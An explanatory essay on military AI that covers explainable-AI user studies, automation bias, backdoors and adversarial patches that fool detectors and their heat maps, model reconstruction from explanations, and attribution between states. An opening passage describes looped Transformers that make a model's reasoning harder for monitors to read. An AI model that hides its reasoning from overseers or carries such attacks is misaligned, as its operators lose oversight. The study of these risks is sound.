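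In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and their co-authors had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes. Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal calculations before writing the next word, so it can do more of its work in numbers that nobody can read. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. A military force that relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore lose this check when its supplier delivers the next version.

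### DARPA's tests with users

DARPA ran its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency chose intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as test areas because both matter to the Pentagon. The programme aimed for what Gunning called "appropriate trust", meaning that users know when to rely on a system and when not to.

The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, according to Turek, who took over from Gunning. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped participants make better decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting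 them could make people perform worse.

Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell how much explanations would help a commander. The last finding matters most for targeting, because someone with 72 seconds for each recommendation has little time to study a heat map.

In one study, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to teach them how a classifier recognised a collapsed lung. They could then predict the classifier's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. That ability to predict is close to what a commander needs.

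*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a team's account of its work in the programme, is more cautious. The team concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation. It also found that many software agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and were not well suited to explanation.

### Explanations of wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked about 1,600 online workers to judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law-school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the workers gave them advice. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better with explanations than with a simple confidence score.

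Readable models can cause similar trouble. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, as Rudin would hope. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large error on an unusual apartment, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

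The closest parallel to the launcher alert comes from hospitals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps that could have revealed the bias, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

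Explanations can help when they make an answer quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the error easy to spot. A marked load of logs would be such an explanation. Wood adds that a plainly wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation, because the system has failed at something it was presented as able to do.

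### Automation bias in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its performance justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how willing people are to change their minds on software's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

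Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Among people who received AI advice, the chance of switching answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 answering both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was also right, so switching was not always a mistake.

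A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

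The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet they count 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 with AI advice that I would expect before any exclusions, given 236 cadets, five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions. If they kept nearly all of these trials, the 45% includes many in which the person had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

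The cadets did better than the civilians, but it is unclear why. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The result is based on 20 errors by cadets, and the civilians took the survey three years earlier.

The more useful finding for commanders may be that a single sentence about testing changed what the cadets did. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the source was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Neither experiment offered explanations.

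### Can an explanation expose an attack?

A heat map can help when an attack leaves something odd in the picture. If a printed patch on a bus makes the detector report a missile launcher, a good map will mark the patch, and the operator can see that it has nothing to do with missiles. Maps can also reveal that a model is relying on a misleading background. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Of 27 students with some machine-learning training, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

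Inspectors can use the same approach to look for backdoors before a force approves a model. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with an explanation tool identified poisoned classifiers better than automated systems alone. The tool created altered pictures that approximated the trigger, and the person judged whether they showed a planted pattern. The work also showed that an enemy doesn't need the exact trigger to exploit a backdoor, so someone other than the original attacker could use it.

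Faults are much harder to find when nobody knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that the methods it tested worked poorly then, especially when the misleading feature was something like a slight blur. Some methods also raised suspicion about models that had no such fault. Attackers can target the explanation as well. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2019) presented patches that changed a classifier's label while the heat map highlighted other parts of the image.

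A more basic problem is that operators see explanations only for alerts, so they get none when the detector misses a marked launcher. To catch the miss, someone would have to examine the frames in which the detector found nothing, which is most of them.

Even a faithful explanation does not help a commander detect a perfect forgery. An inflatable launcher has tubes, so the explanation highlights them just as it would on a real launcher. The explanation also covers only the label, so it cannot show that counterfeit satellite signals have shifted the coordinates.

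### Openness and secrecy

Explanations also help an enemy who gets hold of them. For the simple detector that multiplies 10,000 pixels by 10,000 weights, a gradient map with exact values is a complete list of the weights. Someone who could see only the detector's scores would need 10,001 well-chosen pictures to work out the weights and the constant. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proved that gradients also greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to reconstruct a simple two-layer network. A coloured map on a tablet reveals less, but an enemy who captured the tablet could still learn which parts of a launcher to cover.

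Secrecy at least makes the enemy's work slower and less certain. An attacker without the model has to practise on a substitute and hope the attack also works on the real one. The delay may be enough to protect the detector if the force retrains it every few weeks.

The case against relying on secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. A force can change a stolen key in minutes, but a detector has no key, so if the enemy obtains its weights, the force has to retrain it and update every drone. Every flight over enemy territory carries that risk. RAND's experiment with a substitute model also showed that secrecy can provide only limited protection. Secrecy also hides faults from outsiders who might have reported them.

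A force doesn't have to choose one policy for everyone. It could give each group what its task requires:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Operators | Heat maps for current alerts and examples of past mistakes |
| Commanders | Error rates by terrain and weather, and known weaknesses |
| Legal reviewers and independent testers | Weights, training records and all trial results, at a secure site |
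| Investigators | Stored pictures, logs and the exact weights used |
| Allies who use the system | Error rates, file hashes and supervised tests |
| Legislators and the public | Which tests took place, who ran them and broad results |

Known weaknesses are the hardest information to decide whether to disclose. If testers discover that the detector misses launchers marked with a yellow square, every crew needs to know, but a warning to every crew would also reach the enemy. The force could warn crews at once, retrain the detector and publish the fault after the last drone has the new version, much as software companies do with security flaws. Until then, it should assume that the warning will leak. To prepare, testers can give a red team the weights before the detector enters service, so that the force knows how well it performs against an attacker who has them.

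## What happens between states when an AI system may have been deceived?

Suppose a detector mistakes a ferry for a missile boat, and a warship sinks the ferry. The ferry's government will want to know whether the attack was deliberate, and the warship's government may not know why it happened. The detector may have malfunctioned, interference meant for someone else may have fed it false input, or an enemy may have deliberately attacked it. Attribution means working out which of these happened and who was responsible.

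### Three causes that look alike

Each cause calls for a different response, but the evidence often fits more than one.

| Cause | Suitable response | Why it is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Withdraw the model, pay compensation, retrain | A natural weakness can behave like a planted backdoor |
| Accident of war, such as spoofing aimed at other people's drones | Ask whoever is responsible to stop, switch to other sensors | The false signals may be the same as in a targeted attack |
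| Attack on the model | Protest, impose sanctions or retaliate, search the supply chain | A backdoor planted before approval leaves the approved files unchanged |

A file check will show whether someone altered the weights after approval, but not who did it. There may also be many suspects. According to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, cyber attacks on such systems often take less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training them.

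Two governments can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose investigators find a pattern in the training images that appears in 80% of attacks and 20% of innocent failures. As with launcher alerts, finding it multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the two rates, which is four.

An engineer and a minister can weigh the same evidence correctly and still reach very different probabilities of an attack. The engineer, who starts out believing that one serious failure in 50 comes from an attack, ends with 8%. The minister, who starts out thinking in the middle of a crisis that an attack is as likely as an accident, ends with 80%.

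Governments also have reasons to lie. A government may blame spoofing for a ferry it sank through carelessness, or call the result a malfunction after poisoning a rival's data. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that whether data poisoning breaches the legal rule against intervening in another state's affairs depends on the outcome the attacker intended. The victim has to guess that intention from the corrupted data alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that a force trying only to fool a targeting system could cause civilian harm or escalation it didn't intend.

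The other side usually sees only what a force does. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of the chatbot's false report, Beijing would have seen an armed boarding rather than a software error.

### Twenty-four minutes

Imagine a frigate patrolling a strait. Its tracking software reports four missile boats 40 kilometres away, approaching at 40 knots, and labels the movement an attack. The captain believes the boats must come within 10 kilometres to fire. At 40 knots they cover about 1.23 kilometres a minute, so the captain expects them to be in range in about 24 minutes.

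The frigate's own radar would be a good independent check, but the curve of the Earth hides the boats at first. With the antenna h₁ metres above the sea and the top of the boat h₂ metres above it, the radar can detect the boat at a distance in kilometres of roughly:

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna 25 metres up can detect a boat 4 metres high from about 29 kilometres. The boats would reach that distance after nine minutes, which leaves the captain 15 minutes. The times below are rough estimates for this example.

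| Check | Time | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Look up which sensors produced the tracks | 1 minute | Whether they all depend on AIS, which is easy to forge |
| Hash the software and weights again | Under 1 minute | Whether the files have changed since approval |
| Run the saved inputs through a second approved model | 2 minutes | Whether the models disagree about the label "attack" |
| Call the other navy | A few minutes, if it answers | What the other side claims |
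| Wait for the ship's radar | 9 minutes | Whether anything is there |
| Send a helicopter | 13 minutes | Whether the objects are missile boats |
| Order a new satellite image | Often hours | Whether boats were there when the satellite passed |
| Search the model for a backdoor | Minutes to days | How suspicious the model looks |
| Find out who forged the tracks | Weeks or longer | Who was responsible |

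The helicopter takes off after 10 minutes, flies at 250 kilometres an hour and can identify a boat from 10 kilometres away. If the radar shows nothing when the boats should be in range, the tracks are probably false and the captain can hold fire. If the radar shows four echoes, they may come from fishing boats or radar spoofing, and the helicopter crew can check.

An empty AIS map would not prove that no ships were there. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) reports that satellite images showed seven supertankers off Iran that had no digital trace. But the captain doesn't need to know who forged the tracks. Whether the boats exist matters more for the decision to fire, and most of the checks that can be finished in time address that question.

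Nuclear early warning leaves much less time for checking. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and leaders have only part of that time to decide. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that AI outside nuclear systems could further shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. It adds that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting.

### The false alarm of 1983

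Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

Petrov was an engineer who didn't yet fully trust the system. He later said that the alert had passed its many layers of automatic checks suspiciously fast. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and ground radars had not detected any. He could use this evidence to judge the alert without tracing the software fault.

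The case is a single example, although it is often cited as proof that people should stay in control. By the method used for the drone trials, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Petrov later put the chance that he had been right at about 50-50. A different report from him also might not have led to war, because others would have decided whether to launch.

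People can also reject correct information. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after reporting that it was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded it as climbing.

Deliberate deception would have been harder for Petrov to recognise. Five missiles seemed implausible partly because the alarm was an accident. An enemy forging an attack to provoke a response could have shown him the hundreds of missiles he expected in a real attack.

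### RAND Europe and the Atlantic Council

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a situation where no state expects to get a decisive advantage by using force, even by striking first.

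Deterrence depends on rivals believing that a force will work. RAND found that British defence loses credibility with adversaries and allies if its AI systems are even perceived as vulnerable. A rival could therefore benefit from merely claiming to have planted a backdoor, and Britain might be unable to disprove the claim.

RAND also found that attacks on AI may favour the offence. A trick that works only once could be enough for a surprise attack, while the defender has to protect every system all the time. However, an earlier RAND study by Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks meant to hide objects were impractical. The findings are compatible, because the newer study covers a wider range of attacks and finds only that they may favour the attacker.

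Two more findings concern attribution. States may misjudge one another because a fragile model's ordinary failures look like deliberate attacks. Cheaper tools also let non-state groups attack AI systems, so there are more possible culprits.

The most dangerous case involves networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who meant to disable a conventional system could accidentally disrupt nuclear command, and the victim might mistake this for the start of a first strike. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed into the wider nuclear enterprise.

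Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is. RAND recommends that governments:

- raise attacks on AI in international talks about AI;
- share information about threats and incidents with allies;
- review serious incidents to establish their causes;
- train people outside the technical teams;
- make systems more robust, with recovery plans and fallbacks;
- develop red lines, planned responses and communication channels with adversaries.

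In March 2026 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published a calmer assessment with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. It argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerabilities compared with existing cyber risks, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception, and that interference matters more once forces depend on AI. The council considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power.

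Workshop participants ranked possible responses to a hypothetical attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They ranked diplomacy and electronic warfare highest, ahead of physical strikes, and considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse unacceptable. Electronic warfare may be less safe than its high ranking suggests, because jamming and spoofing can cause ambiguous failures in AI systems, which make a crisis harder to understand.

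The claim that nothing is fundamentally new is debatable. Decoys are old, but a backdoor in a learned model can go undetected even when the owner can inspect every weight, and a painted pattern can cause an error without anyone breaking into the system. Still, the disagreement has little effect on the advice. The Atlantic Council also finds that foreign interference is hard to distinguish from system failure. It recommends rehearsed secondary systems, more varied early warning and clearer escalation thresholds, which overlap with RAND's proposals for fallbacks and red lines.

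### What rivals can do without revealing their models

States sometimes use confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises, to show that they are not preparing an attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US-China channel for AI incidents, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed it the next day. The US and Chinese passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident. They match closely, except that the US passage uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese passage uses "AI".

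VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who differ on what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant, suggests an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report incidents.

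The frigate's false tracks might not qualify under either idea. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, according to the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as open round the clock. The centres carry notices of missile launches, among other things. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under an older agreement. But those notices cover planned launches, so a government can't use them to warn of a failure it doesn't expect.

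A communication channel between states also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if one government answers promptly, the other may not believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

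Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

States can also declare limits. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jiang would add a ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. Both proposals would still allow attacks that a person orders. A promise not to attack nuclear command systems at all would go further. But for it to work where networks overlap, each state might have to tell the other which networks serve its nuclear forces, which would also give its rival a list of targets.

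Shared test standards would reveal less, because two states could agree on how to test a model against spoofed inputs and then run the tests privately. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared standards might prevent some accidents, but neither state would know whether the other had run the tests or acted on the results.

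### Proving it to a rival

A force that checks its own drone has the approved weights, the trial results and control of the keys, but a rival has none of these. Suppose a frigate fires on a fishing boat, and its government insists that the model was intact and that forged tracks caused the mistake. The government could publish the model's hash, but nobody else has seen the file, so other states could not use the hash to learn how the model behaves.

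A hash handed over in peacetime would be more useful, because the rival could compare it with the one reported after the incident. A match would suggest that the file had not changed.

The rival would also have to trust the device that reports the hash. Attestation relies on a security chip, and a government that controls the chip's keys could make it sign any value. If the rival supplied the chip instead, the frigate's government would fear that it was a listening device. Verifying nuclear warheads for disarmament poses a similar problem. The host wants equipment that cannot leak secrets, and the inspectors want equipment that the host cannot rig. Researchers have experimented with jointly built devices that measure a warhead and display only whether it passes. But a crew can replace an AI model in minutes, whereas a warhead stays the same between inspections.

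Letting the rival test the model would be more persuasive, but every test would help the rival learn how to fool it. Even with a zero-knowledge proof of the model's output, the rival would have to decide whether the input was the one the ship received.

A force also has good reason to want the truth about its own model, but its rival knows that the force may benefit from lying about it to others. If the force admits that someone tampered with the model, it reveals to every adversary that its systems are vulnerable.

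Evidence from outside the model avoids some of these problems. Counterfeit satellite signals can cover a wide area, so civilian ships and other countries' receivers may record them, as happened in the Gulf in 2026. A government could cite those recordings without revealing anything about its software. It would rarely have such outside evidence of a poisoned image collection, or of a painted pattern that only one camera recorded.
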